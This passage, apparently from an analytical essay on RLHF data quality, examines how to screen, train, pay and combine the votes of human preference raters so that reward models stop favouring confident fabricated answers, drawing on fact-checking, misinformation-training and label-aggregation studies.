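Nobody appears to have hired preference raters by reflection score and compared the resulting data. The nearest evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 American crowdworkers to each judge the accuracy of 20 news stories from the headline and opening. The stories came from a set of 207, most of which Facebook's algorithms had picked out as widely shared or possibly misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207.

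The researchers then compared the average ratings of different crowds of 26 with the professionals' ratings. Crowds with above-median reflection scores matched the professionals better than crowds from the lower half did (P = 0.01), but not significantly better than mixed crowds did (P = 0.74). When 26 people rate a story, their errors largely cancel out, so choosing better raters adds little.

Choosing reflective people roughly halved the number needed for the crowd to agree with the professionals as well as the professionals agreed with one another. Allen and colleagues put the cost of a ten-person crowd at about $0.90 a story, so halving the crowd would save around 45 cents a story, minus the cost of testing people and turning away the less reflective half.

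Preference data usually has few raters per pair. OpenAI's summarisation project normally collected one label for each comparison, which should make the choice of rater matter more. But a reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so random mistakes partly cancel out, while a shared attraction to confident answers does not. We can't tell from the fact-checking results whether reflective people are less attracted to confidence or just make fewer random mistakes.

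*Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* gives another reason for caution. Reflection predicted the workers' judgment only slightly better than age did (a correlation of 0.154 against 0.125), so the case for hiring by reflection score is only slightly stronger than the case for hiring older people. A follow-up, *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), also gave workers reflection puzzles, but the researchers didn't use the answers as a quality check.

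### Screening with known-answer pairs

With known-answer pairs, the team can count how often each applicant chooses the fabrication, rather than guess how a trait relates to the job. But a short test measures an individual imprecisely. If an applicant's true error rate is near 50%, the standard error after n pairs is √(0.25/n), which is about 11 percentage points for 20 pairs. To estimate the rate to within 10 points either way with 95% confidence, the team needs about 96 pairs (from 1.96 × √(0.25/n) = 0.10).

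At three minutes a pair, 96 pairs take nearly five hours. At £13 an hour, that costs about £62 per applicant, compared with £13 for 20 pairs. The team also has to pay experts to write and check the pairs.

Twenty pairs are too few to judge one person fairly. If the team accepts anyone with up to eight mistakes, an applicant who tosses a coin will pass 25% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 30% will fail 11% of the time. But for improving a whole group of raters, 20 pairs do much better than the trait test, because an applicant's score on them would correlate at about 0.75 with their true rate. With the same assumptions as before, the results for fabrications like the Zurich trial are:

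| Screen | Votes for the fabrication | Its lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 |
| Trait test, top half | 57% | 0.29 |
| Trait test, top quarter | 55% | 0.22 |
| 20 known-answer pairs, top half | 53% | 0.11 |
| 20 known-answer pairs, top quarter | 49% | −0.06 |

If the standard deviation of raters' true rates is 12 points, even two known-answer pairs would be about as informative as a trait test with a correlation of 0.3. If it were 5 points, it would take about ten pairs to match the trait test. This comparison also assumes that the pairs resemble the work the raters will do, since a person who spots invented medical trials may still miss an invented court case.

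Applicants can game this test too. If the fabrication is always the confident answer, someone who notices can get full marks by choosing the less confident answer every time. The team therefore needs some pairs in which the accurate answer is the confident one, and it should score the two kinds separately. If the two kinds are split evenly, a 20-pair test has only ten pairs with a confident fabrication, and the standard error for those rises to 16 points.

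An applicant could probably use a chatbot with a search tool to discover that the Zurich trial doesn't exist. The team shouldn't respond by telling applicants to rely on their own knowledge, because it wants raters who look things up. The worst case is an applicant who uses a chatbot to pass the test and then stops checking claims once hired. Someone who keeps using the chatbot at work may give accurate labels, but the team will be paying human wages for a model's judgments.

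Hiding pairs with known answers among the ordinary ones is a better defence, since raters can't tell when they need to be careful. The summarisation project similarly drew 10–20% of each person's comparisons from a shared pool to check agreement. If 10% of a rater's pairs had known answers, the team would have 96 results after 960 comparisons, or 48 hours of work. The team could hire people on a short test and use these results to decide whether to keep them, although by then some bad labels would already be in the data.

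### Whose preferences remain

Every screen narrows the group of people whose preferences count, and even a weak test can narrow it a lot. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants differ by half a standard deviation in their average score on a reflection test, perhaps because one group is working in a second language. If the team keeps the top quarter overall, the higher-scoring group will fill about two-thirds of the places, while average resistance to fluent nonsense will rise by only 0.38 standard deviations. Taking the top quarter of each group would keep the groups equal in size, but OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that it couldn't legally hire contractors on demographic criteria.

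In the study by Allen and colleagues, crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did. Using only Democrats also halved the number of people needed, as did using only reflective people. Few developers would defend a screen that hired only Democrats, even if it improved accuracy. Many Republicans also distrust fact-checkers, so the standard of accuracy is in dispute.

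OpenAI found that reward models trained on some of its raters could also predict the preferences of others. Its researchers split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But all these raters had passed the same screening, so the result doesn't show that they shared the preferences of people who had failed it.

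One reply to the objection is that a screen for fabrications is meant to catch mistakes, not preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates responses with no real preference behind them, which developers should exclude or give less weight, from genuine preferences, which they should keep even when people disagree. A rater fooled by the Zurich trial doesn't fit neatly into either category. They may sincerely prefer an answer backed by a large trial and choose it again next week, but only because they think the trial took place. Most such raters would presumably change their minds if they learned the trial was invented, so discounting their votes arguably gives them more of what they want.

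A team could therefore give factual and value judgments to different people. Raters who do well on known-answer pairs would check the claims, and a much broader group would judge tone, length and usefulness. The broader group would still need some quality control. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* reports removing hundreds of raters for poor work, even though its dataset was designed to capture different values.

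This would work well for the vitamin C question. The fact-checkers would reject the answer with the invented trial, and the broader group would compare only the answers that passed. Asking the broader group to ignore accuracy while both answers are on the screen isn't enough, because people's overall impressions affect how they judge separate qualities.

The division doesn't hold when a true answer misleads by leaving something out. If an answer about raising the minimum wage mentions job losses but not higher pay, whether that is a factual fault or a reasonable choice of emphasis depends partly on the reader's values. Someone also has to decide how much a small error should count against an otherwise more useful answer, which isn't a factual question. Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify which aim should take priority when helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness conflict.

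Even professional fact-checkers often disagree. The three in the study by Allen and colleagues gave the same verdict on only 49% of the stories, and their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.56 for political stories and 0.69 for non-political ones. A team could use several checkers with different politics and drop the pairs they disagree on, but the reward model would then learn least about accuracy on the most contested subjects.

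## Training raters and redesigning the task

A team can try to make its raters better at catching fabrications by training them or changing the task. The results are easy to misread, because a rater who has merely become suspicious of everything will also reject more fabrications.

Suppose a rater judges answers one at a time and accepts 80% of the accurate ones and 50% of the fabrications. Two training courses might change that as follows:

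| | Accurate answers accepted | Fabrications accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Picks the accurate answer in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 72% |
| After a course that teaches suspicion | 60% | 27% | 0.84 | 72% |
| After a course that teaches discrimination | 80% | 27% | 1.44 | 85% |

The last column is Φ(d′/√2), the standard signal detection formula for choosing between two items, where Φ converts standard deviations on a normal curve back into a share. A team that counted only accepted fabrications would think the two courses equally good. But a course that only makes raters more suspicious teaches the reward model nothing new, because suspicion, like generosity, mostly cancels out when a rater compares two answers. Such a course can even do harm if raters score answers one at a time and only some of them take it.

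Raters can also become suspicious of confident writing in particular. In the audit example, the average rater gave a confident tone a weight of 0.6, and so chose the accurate answer 60% of the time when the fabrication was the confident one and 83% when it wasn't. If a course changed that weight to −0.6, the two figures would swap. The rater would seem much better on pairs like the vitamin C one, but would be no better at recognising the truth. A weight of zero would give 73% on both kinds of pair. That would be a real gain, since the reward model would stop learning to favour the tone, but a team can only tell these outcomes apart by testing raters on both kinds.

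### Training against misinformation

Most of the evidence on training comes from research on false news. The best-known training is *Bad News*, a browser game in which the player runs a fake news site and learns six manipulation techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Its designers call this inoculation because it exposes players to a weak dose of manipulation before they face the real thing.

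Early studies reported that players became better at spotting false posts. But one of them had asked people about 18 false posts and only three true ones, which made it hard to separate skill from general suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. This is close to what raters do in a preference comparison. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not change this measure, but players called more items of both kinds false.

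*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) supported them with new data. Four teams of Canadian psychology students repeated the experiment with 353 undergraduates, who rated 24 false and eight true posts before and after playing either *Bad News* or Tetris. After *Bad News*, belief in the false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones by 0.51. The area under the curve, which measures how well the students told true posts from false ones, did not improve, and the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on it than if it had one. One team found a slightly larger drop for false posts, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04).

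The game's defenders have since replied with far more data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the experiments all used false items that were unusually obvious, for example, pooling more of them wouldn't correct for that.

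A separate analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled individual data from 30 experiments and reached the less cheerful conclusion. These are the changes relative to untrained people, taken from its supplementary tables, with the range of plausible values in brackets:

| Intervention | People | Discrimination (d′) | Strictness (c) |
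|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for accuracy | 1,246 | +0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| Feedback | 57 | +0.15 (−0.21 to 0.51) | +0.21 (−0.09 to 0.53) |
| Media literacy lessons | 5,015 | +0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | +0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Reminders to consider accuracy | 1,150 | +0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | +0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |

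Only payment clearly improved discrimination. Media literacy lessons probably helped a little, but they also made people stricter. The inoculation result comes from 729 people and is consistent with a modest benefit, so it doesn't flatly contradict Simchon and colleagues. Neither inoculation nor media literacy lessons clearly helped less reflective people more than reflective ones, so there is no sign that such training closes the gap between raters.

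Even if the defenders are right, *Bad News* may be the wrong course for raters. It teaches people to notice trolling, polarising language and conspiracy theories, and the Zurich trial contains none of these. A course for raters can't rely on surface signs in the same way, because well-sourced answers also contain named cities and exact percentages. It would probably do better to teach raters how to check whether a trial exists.

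### Feedback, and how long training lasts

The game *Bad News* may work better if players then practise judging posts and get feedback. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) first reports an experiment in which 191 people played the game and then rated 12 posts. Half of them were told after each post whether it was real and which trick it used. A week later, everyone rated a different set of posts, which they had last seen before the game. Compared with the group without feedback, the feedback group rated the false posts as less reliable (by 0.56 standard deviations) and the real ones as more reliable (by 1.03). Suspicion alone can't explain this, because it would have lowered the ratings of real posts too. Ratings in the feedback group also varied less, which may mean that the exercise helped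 people whom the game alone had not.

One reason for caution about these figures is that each set contained only three real posts. Another is that the exercise praised people only for ratings near the ends of the scale. Someone who learns to give a 7 instead of a 5 and a 1 instead of a 3 will widen the gap between the average ratings of real and false posts without sorting them any better. Feedback also helped in a second experiment, in a version that only told people whether they were right or wrong. But some of the researchers helped develop the game, so an independent test would be welcome.

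The natural way to train raters with feedback is to show them the correct answer to some known-answer pairs after each choice. Feedback also helped Jones and colleagues' participants resist a consistently wrong model. The main drawback is that a pair can't be used for testing once raters have seen its answer, so experts have to keep writing new ones. As with a screening test, the exercise fails if the pairs follow a pattern, such as the fabricated answer always being the more detailed one.

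Leder and colleagues followed people for at most one week, and they cite earlier work in which the effect of inoculation faded, sometimes quickly, unless people practised. The pooled analysis has follow-ups at three and four weeks. According to its abstract, discrimination had improved by then, but in the tables untrained people improved as well, by 0.15 at three weeks and 0.18 at four. Over the same periods, people who had taken media literacy lessons lost 0.07 relative to the untrained group, and people who had received inoculation lost 0.22. The loss in the media literacy group is about as large as the lessons' whole initial benefit.

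All of this evidence concerns news. If raters forget their training at a similar rate, a single training day at the start of a six-month project would do little for most of the data. Short feedback exercises every week or two would make more sense, and pairs with known answers, hidden among the regular ones, would show whether the exercises were still working.

### Letting raters look things up

People can't recognise an invented trial by thinking harder, so giving them evidence ought to help more than giving them advice. *Catch Me if You Search* tested this with 560 Americans recruited online, who each judged nine answers that language models had written to general questions. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor error and three contained a major one. A third of the participants saw only the answers, a third also saw the top three Google results for the question, and the rest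 had to run a search themselves from a pre-filled query and upload a screenshot of what they found.

Their average accuracy ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

| | Genuine | Minor error | Major error | Genuine minus minor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 |
| Supplied results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

Both kinds of search lowered belief in the false answers without lowering belief in the genuine ones, which much of the misinformation training fails to do. Supplied results left belief in the genuine answers unchanged, while searching for themselves made people trust those answers more, though that difference was only just significant. The quality of the results doesn't explain the difference, since about 91% of the searches in both groups turned up at least one correct answer. The researchers suggest that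 people are suspicious when a system produces evidence in its own favour.

People still missed many errors when they could use search. Although the correct answer was usually on the screen, they rated answers with a minor error at about 3.4, on the "accurate" side of the scale.

The experiment also measured need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. People who scored high on it gave lower ratings to the major errors, but they did no better than others on the minor errors or the genuine answers. They were more confident in their judgments throughout. A data team that gave more weight to confident raters would therefore partly be rewarding a personality trait, without getting better judgments of subtle errors.

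Real raters may benefit less. Participants had to prove that they had searched, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were only told to check facts and had little time to do so. The questions also came from a benchmark of popular misconceptions, which many web pages correct. Nobody has written a page saying that the Zurich trial never took place. A rater who searches for it will find other vitamin C trials, or nothing, and has to decide whether that means the trial never happened.

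At £13 an hour, a pair of answers that takes three minutes to compare costs 65p. Two extra minutes of searching for each answer would add about 87p. Supplying search results automatically saves most of that money and, in this experiment, worked about as well against false answers. This would fail if the search returned pages that repeated the fabrication.

### Does the length of an answer matter?

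A team might also hope that shorter answers are easier to check. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to questions from a critical thinking test. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the final yes-or-no conclusion and left the reasoning alone. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length afterwards. From their estimates, participants accepted answers at these rates:

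| Length | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71% | 75% (58 to 87%) |
| Medium | 81% | 46% (29 to 64%) |
| Long | 80% | 69% (51 to 83%) |

Participants could tell right from wrong among the medium answers, but hardly at all among the long ones and not at all among the short ones. This is weak evidence for medium length, because the seven wrong answers were split between three groups, leaving only two or three per group on average. A single glaring error among the medium answers could produce the pattern. The ranges overlap, and longer answers also took longer to read, so the study can't separate length from time or fatigue.

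The study is small, but it shows how easily people miss an error they could catch without outside knowledge. Participants earned $70 an hour and the conclusion contradicted the reasoning directly above it, yet they accepted most of the short and long wrong answers. Some noticed the switch and said so in their comments, but many trusted the conclusion because the steps before it were sound. A fabricated trial is harder to catch because nothing else in the answer contradicts it.

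I wouldn't cap the length of answers based on this evidence. A cap would also leave the reward model without ratings of the long answers that users often want. A better experiment would compare versions of each answer at 50, 100 and 150 words, all containing the same error.

### Asking about facts first

On most rating forms, raters choose the better answer and decide for themselves how much truth matters. Asking them about factual accuracy first takes a few seconds and makes them consider it before they settle on a favourite. This has some indirect support, since repeating a claim does much less to make people believe it if they judged its truth when they first read it. However, in the pooled news experiments, reminders to consider accuracy made no clear difference to how well people told true news from false.

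Even when raters score accuracy separately, their overall impression of a response can influence that score, as probably happened with MultiPref's truthfulness ratings. Having different people judge accuracy and overall quality helps only partly, because an assertive tone seems to have hidden errors even from crowdworkers whose only job was to mark them.

Adding more questions doesn't make raters judge each quality separately either. Oliveira and colleagues gave three evaluators, all academics, a form with a question, a score and a written explanation for each quality. In the first round, the explanations were often superficial and sometimes contradicted the scores. The researchers found the form too demanding and replaced it with a short yes-or-no report of errors. With only three evaluators, this is closer to an anecdote than a measurement, but most people who have filled in a long feedback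 form will find it believable.

A more thorough approach is to have raters mark each checkable claim and look it up. A rater who reads "A 2014 trial in Zurich found 38% fewer colds" then checks whether the trial exists, and the prose around the claim matters less. If each answer contains five claims and each claim takes a minute to check, a pair of answers takes ten minutes longer to rate and costs about £2.80 instead of 65p. A team could afford that for a sample of pairs, or for answers that cite studies and figures, but perhaps not for everything.

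Claim checking fails in two predictable ways. It passes an answer in which every sentence is true but something important is missing, like the investment advice that left out the risks. It can also lead raters to treat "I couldn't find it" as "false". They would then penalize obscure but genuine studies along with invented ones, and the model would learn to cite only famous results. The form should therefore record "contradicted" and "not found" separately, and someone with access to the medical literature should check the claims marked "not found".

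### The trouble with "cannot tell"

It seems obvious that raters should be able to say when they don't know which answer is true, because a forced guess looks the same in the data as an informed choice.

Whether a "can't tell" option helps depends on who uses it. Take the 60% vote for the Zurich trial, and suppose that 20 out of 100 raters recognise the fabrication. The other 80 can't tell which answer is accurate, and 60 of them choose the fabricated one because it sounds better, while 20 choose the accurate one. If all 80 used the option, only the 20 informed votes would remain, all for the accurate answer. But the 60 who prefer the fabrication may well believe that they can tell. If only the 20 uninformed raters who chose the accurate answer use the option, the fabrication wins 60 votes to 20. The option then makes the data worse, raising the fabrication's share from 60% to 75% and its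 lead in reward from 0.41 to 1.10.

The second outcome is plausible because participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study hardly ever declined to answer when they could see an AI's answer, and raters always see one.

It would be safer to attach a "cannot tell" button to the accuracy question and send the pairs marked that way to a fact-checker than to drop the votes. Pay also affects how raters use the button. If they earn a fixed sum for each pair, pressing it is the fastest way to get through the job, and if they lose money by pressing it, they will guess.

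### Money and time

Paying for accuracy has the best record of the interventions in the table above, and it didn't make people stricter. The gain in discrimination, 0.20, is small. If it carried over to preference rating, the vote for the Zurich trial would fall from 60% to about 54%, roughly what a team would get by keeping only the top quarter of applicants on a trait test. Shaw and Nave saw a larger change when they combined payment with feedback, though part of it came from people solving more puzzles.

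Payment may help less in this setting. News headlines touch on politics, and money may persuade people to set their loyalties aside, but loyalty isn't the problem with vitamin C. The gain was also about 0.33 smaller for people over 50 than for people under 30. And a bonus can only reward choices the team can verify, so the team has to hide pairs with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay for correct choices on those. If a tenth of the pairs have known answers and each correct choice earns £1, the bonus adds at most 10p per pair on average. But if the team's own labels are wrong, it will be paying raters to repeat its mistakes.

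Higher pay also can't make up for a lack of time. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a survey in which people reported relying more on AI when they were short of time or didn't know the subject, and both are true of most raters. Raters paid by the pair can still earn more by rushing, even at a higher rate. Paying by the hour removes that incentive but gives them one to go slowly.

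Some designs force the delay. The same article describes an experiment in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 crowdworkers and made some of them wait, or work through a checklist, before they could accept a simulated AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, these workers did better than those who had received explanations from the AI instead. They also disliked the procedure, which matters because raters can quit at any time. Workers already high in need for cognition gained the most. A compulsory wait may therefore improve the average while widening the gap between careful raters and the rest, who can let the extra thirty seconds pass without thinking about the task.

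### Critiques from another model

The cheapest way to give raters more help is to have a second model criticise both answers. The second model can search faster than a person, and a note such as "no trial matching this description appears in the usual registries" would save the rater most of the work.

Raters may trust a model's critique as readily as they trusted the answer. The critique is also fluent text, and a model can invent a flaw just as it can invent a trial. In a 2021 study from the University of Washington and Microsoft, reported in Communications of the ACM, people were more likely to accept an AI's answer when the AI explained it, whether or not the answer was right.

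Suppose the critic correctly identifies the less accurate answer in 85% of pairs. Raters who choose the accurate answer only 40% of the time on their own would do far better by always following the critic. But they would then all be wrong on the same 15% of pairs, and the reward model would learn the critic's mistakes from unanimous labels. If the critic comes from the same family as the model under training, those mistakes may well include the fabrications that model is most prone to produce.

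A team can limit raters' deference to the critic by having it supply evidence without a verdict, much as the supplied search results did in *Catch Me if You Search*. It can also plant some false critiques among the known-answer pairs. If raters reject the accurate answer whenever the critic objects to it, they are following the critic instead of judging the answers, and the team gains nothing by paying them.

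## Combining votes when many raters share the same weakness

Some raters will fall for confident fabrications however well a team chooses and trains them. If several people judge each pair, the team can take the majority vote or give less weight to the raters who are easily fooled. Both approaches work well when raters make unrelated mistakes, but they can backfire when most raters make the same mistake.

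### More votes can make a label worse

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority verdict becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that people vote independently and each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, extra votes make the verdict worse:

| Each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
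| 60% of the time | 68% | 85% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 15% |

The vitamin C pair belongs in the bottom row, because 60% of raters choose the answer with the invented Zurich trial. If the team trains the reward model on every individual vote from many pairs like this one, the fabricated answers get 0.41 more reward than the alternatives. If it first reduces each set of five votes to one majority label, 68% of the labels favour the fabrication and the gap rises to 0.77. With 25 votes per pair, the gap would be about 1.7. Keeping the individual votes avoids this increase, but the gap of 0.41 remains.

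A team could easily miss the damage because overall accuracy still rises. Suppose a tenth of the pairs contain such fabrications, and each rater judges 85% of the other pairs correctly. Replacing single votes with majorities of five raises overall accuracy from 80.5% to 91%, while accuracy on the pairs with fabrications falls from 40% to 32%.

Condorcet's other condition, independence, often fails too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a set of preference pairs with agreed winners. The majority was right on 92.7% of them. With the same individual error rates but independent errors, it would have been right on 99.5%, and the best single model managed 95.5%. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth as

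effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the panel was worth about two independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.44, or about 2.3. On another task, which tested whether one sentence follows from another, 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

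*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem with 15 models answering legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on such language tasks are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli counted a label as an error only if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. We therefore can't infer much from the estimate about how independently raters judge a convincing fabrication.

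### The Dawid-Skene method

A simple majority counts a careful rater's vote the same as a careless one's. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a standard alternative in 1979, which estimates each rater's reliability from the votes alone. Since the team doesn't know which answer in each pair is better, the method starts from a guess, usually the majority vote. It then alternates between using the current labels to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake and using those error rates to work out the most likely label for each pair.

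Let +1 mean that answer A is better, −1 that answer B is better, and 0 that they tie. Each rater j has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each label for each possible true label:

C_j(t, k) = P(rater j gives label k, if the true label is t)

A perfect rater has 1s on the diagonal, where k equals t, and 0s elsewhere. A rater who avoids hard choices has large entries in the column for ties. Let π(t) be the share of pairs whose true label is t, and y_ij the label that rater j gave to pair i. The probability that pair i has true label t is then

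γ_i(t) = π(t) × ∏_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_s [π(s) × ∏_j C_j(s, y_ij)]

The product covers everyone who judged the pair, and the sum covers the three possible true labels. With these probabilities, the method updates the matrices and the shares:

C_j(t, k) = (sum of γ_i(t) over pairs that j labelled k) / (sum of γ_i(t) over all pairs that j judged)

π(t) = average of γ_i(t) over all pairs

It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Each round fits the votes at least as well as the last, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best available.

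For example, suppose there are no ties and A is the better answer in half the pairs. A rater who is right 90% of the time votes for A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time vote for B. The chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. There is therefore an 80% chance that A is better, because the most reliable rater's vote outweighs the other two. In the next update, the pair counts as 0.8 of a correct vote and 0.2 of a mistake for that rater.

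If a rater is right with the same probability p whichever answer is better, the calculation becomes a weighted vote in which that rater's reliability weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.41 for 60%, and zero for 50%. If every rater has the same p, and it is above one half, the result is an ordinary majority vote. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) studies more generally when a simple majority is as accurate as any method could be.

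Estimating a full confusion matrix for each rater can work better than estimating a single weight when a rater's errors depend on the true label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators whose error rates differed between two classes of item. With three annotators per item, Dawid-Skene, which estimates such a matrix, recovered 88.1% of the true labels, while majority voting and a single weight per annotator both recovered 79.4%.

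The full matrix is less useful for preference data, because A and B are usually just positions on the screen. The matrix can show that a rater favours the answer shown first, but it has no row for pairs where one answer is fabricated.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities also assumes they make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. When Kohli's nine models made mistakes together, Dawid-Skene did no better than a majority vote on RewardBench, and slightly worse on one of the sentence tasks (70.7% against 72.0%). Across four datasets, neither Dawid-Skene nor weighting by measured accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual majority vote and a majority vote of raters who make mistakes independently.

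### Reliability weights in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid-Skene to the helpfulness judgments in MultiPref, the dataset with four raters per pair. They trained language models on the most likely label for each pair, leaving out likely ties and giving more weight to pairs whose reliable raters agreed. The method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all votes counted equally.

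With direct preference optimisation, this raised a Llama-3 model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. The score measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4, adjusted for length. The largest gain was 16 points in the unadjusted score, with a different base model and training method, though a few results got slightly worse. The procedure treated whatever best explained the raters' votes as the "truth" behind the labels, and didn't check any answers against facts.

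A low reliability score may reflect how a rater uses ties as much as how well they judge. Each score is the average of the three diagonal entries in a rater's matrix, so someone who always picks the better answer but never calls a tie scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. The average score in MultiPref was 0.65. Huang and colleagues also found that the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs.

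The weighting gives more weight to pairs on which all raters agree, so a fabrication that fools every rater influences training more than one that some raters catch. With the paper's scaling coefficient set to 1, a pair on which five equally reliable raters agree gets a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.51 for a three-to-two split.

Most results also improved on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify raters, so the researchers used each score's position in the record as a stand-in for the person who gave it. They argue that these positions capture real differences in scoring behaviour, but some of the benefit may come from dropping disputed pairs or giving them less weight.

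Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each rater one reliability, η, and judge the votes against the language model in training instead of the other raters. If the model puts the probability that the chosen answer is better at p, the probability that the vote was correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The rater's new η is the average w over their votes. In training, each vote counts with weight w in the direction the rater chose and 1 − w in the opposite direction.

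With votes from MultiPref's 227 raters, the method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama-3 model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. But it also produced gains of up to 7 points on datasets without rater identities, where Cao and colleagues treated all the votes as one person's. Telling good raters from bad ones may therefore explain little of the MultiPref gains.

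The method also inherits the model's weaknesses. Suppose the model gives the answer with the fabricated Zurich trial a 70% chance of being better, and two raters both start with η at 0.8. The rater who chooses that answer gets a w of 0.90, and the rater who chooses the accurate one gets 0.63. If this happens often, the method will mark down the rater who resists fabrications.

Cao and colleagues prove that their method recovers raters' true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. To test the estimates, they treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random errors, whereas raters who fall for fabrications make systematic errors.

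*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) weights each comparison instead of each rater. A comparison keeps its full weight unless the model's own ranking strongly contradicts it, in which case the weight falls. If the weight reaches zero, training treats the vote as reversed.

In one experiment, researchers took 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, and reversed 10% to 30% of the labels at random. They treated the original labels as correct and used a reward model to judge the results. With ordinary training on the altered labels, the win rate against a model trained on the original labels fell from 46% to 35% as more labels were reversed. With the new weights, it stayed between 53% and 55%. It was already 53% when no labels had been reversed, so correcting mistakes can't explain the whole advantage. The method flagged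 only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at best half of its flags were right.

Random reversals are also easier to handle than errors that depend on a feature of the answers, such as those raters would make if they fell for invented citations. When Luo and colleagues simulated feature-dependent errors, their new method reduced the angle between the learned and true feature weights only from about 34 degrees with ordinary training to 32. With correct labels, the angle was 9 degrees. They note that such errors can make their method fail even when they affect a minority of comparisons.

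Collecting only one vote per pair also limits how well anyone can tell whether a vote is faithful or reversed. Luo and colleagues show that if the two are equally likely and the true reward lead is d, any guess will be wrong at least 1/(1 + e^|d|) of the time, which is 25% for a lead of 1.10.

None of the three studies tested whether the trained models invented fewer facts.

### Equal scores, different weaknesses

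A single weight per rater can hide exactly the difference a team needs to find. Suppose fabrications occur in 10% of pairs, and two raters, Amy and Bob, have these records:

| | Amy | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Right on ordinary pairs | 90% | 85% |
| Right on pairs with a fabrication | 30% | 80% |
| Right overall | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| Weight from overall record | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| Weight for ordinary pairs | 2.20 | 1.73 |
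| Weight for pairs with a fabrication | −0.85 | 1.39 |

Amy and Bob have almost equal overall weights, although Bob is far better at resisting fabrications. On pairs with fabrications, Amy's weight should be negative, because her vote for an answer is evidence against it.

Bob's weight would probably be lower than the table suggests, because the team doesn't know his true record. Suppose four raters like Amy and one like Bob judge each pair. Their majority is right on 99% of ordinary pairs but only 30% of pairs with a fabrication. If the team scores raters against that majority, each of the four appears to be right 89% of the time and Bob 82%. Bob is most useful on pairs with a fabrication, but he agrees with the majority on only 46% of them, which makes him look worse than chance there.

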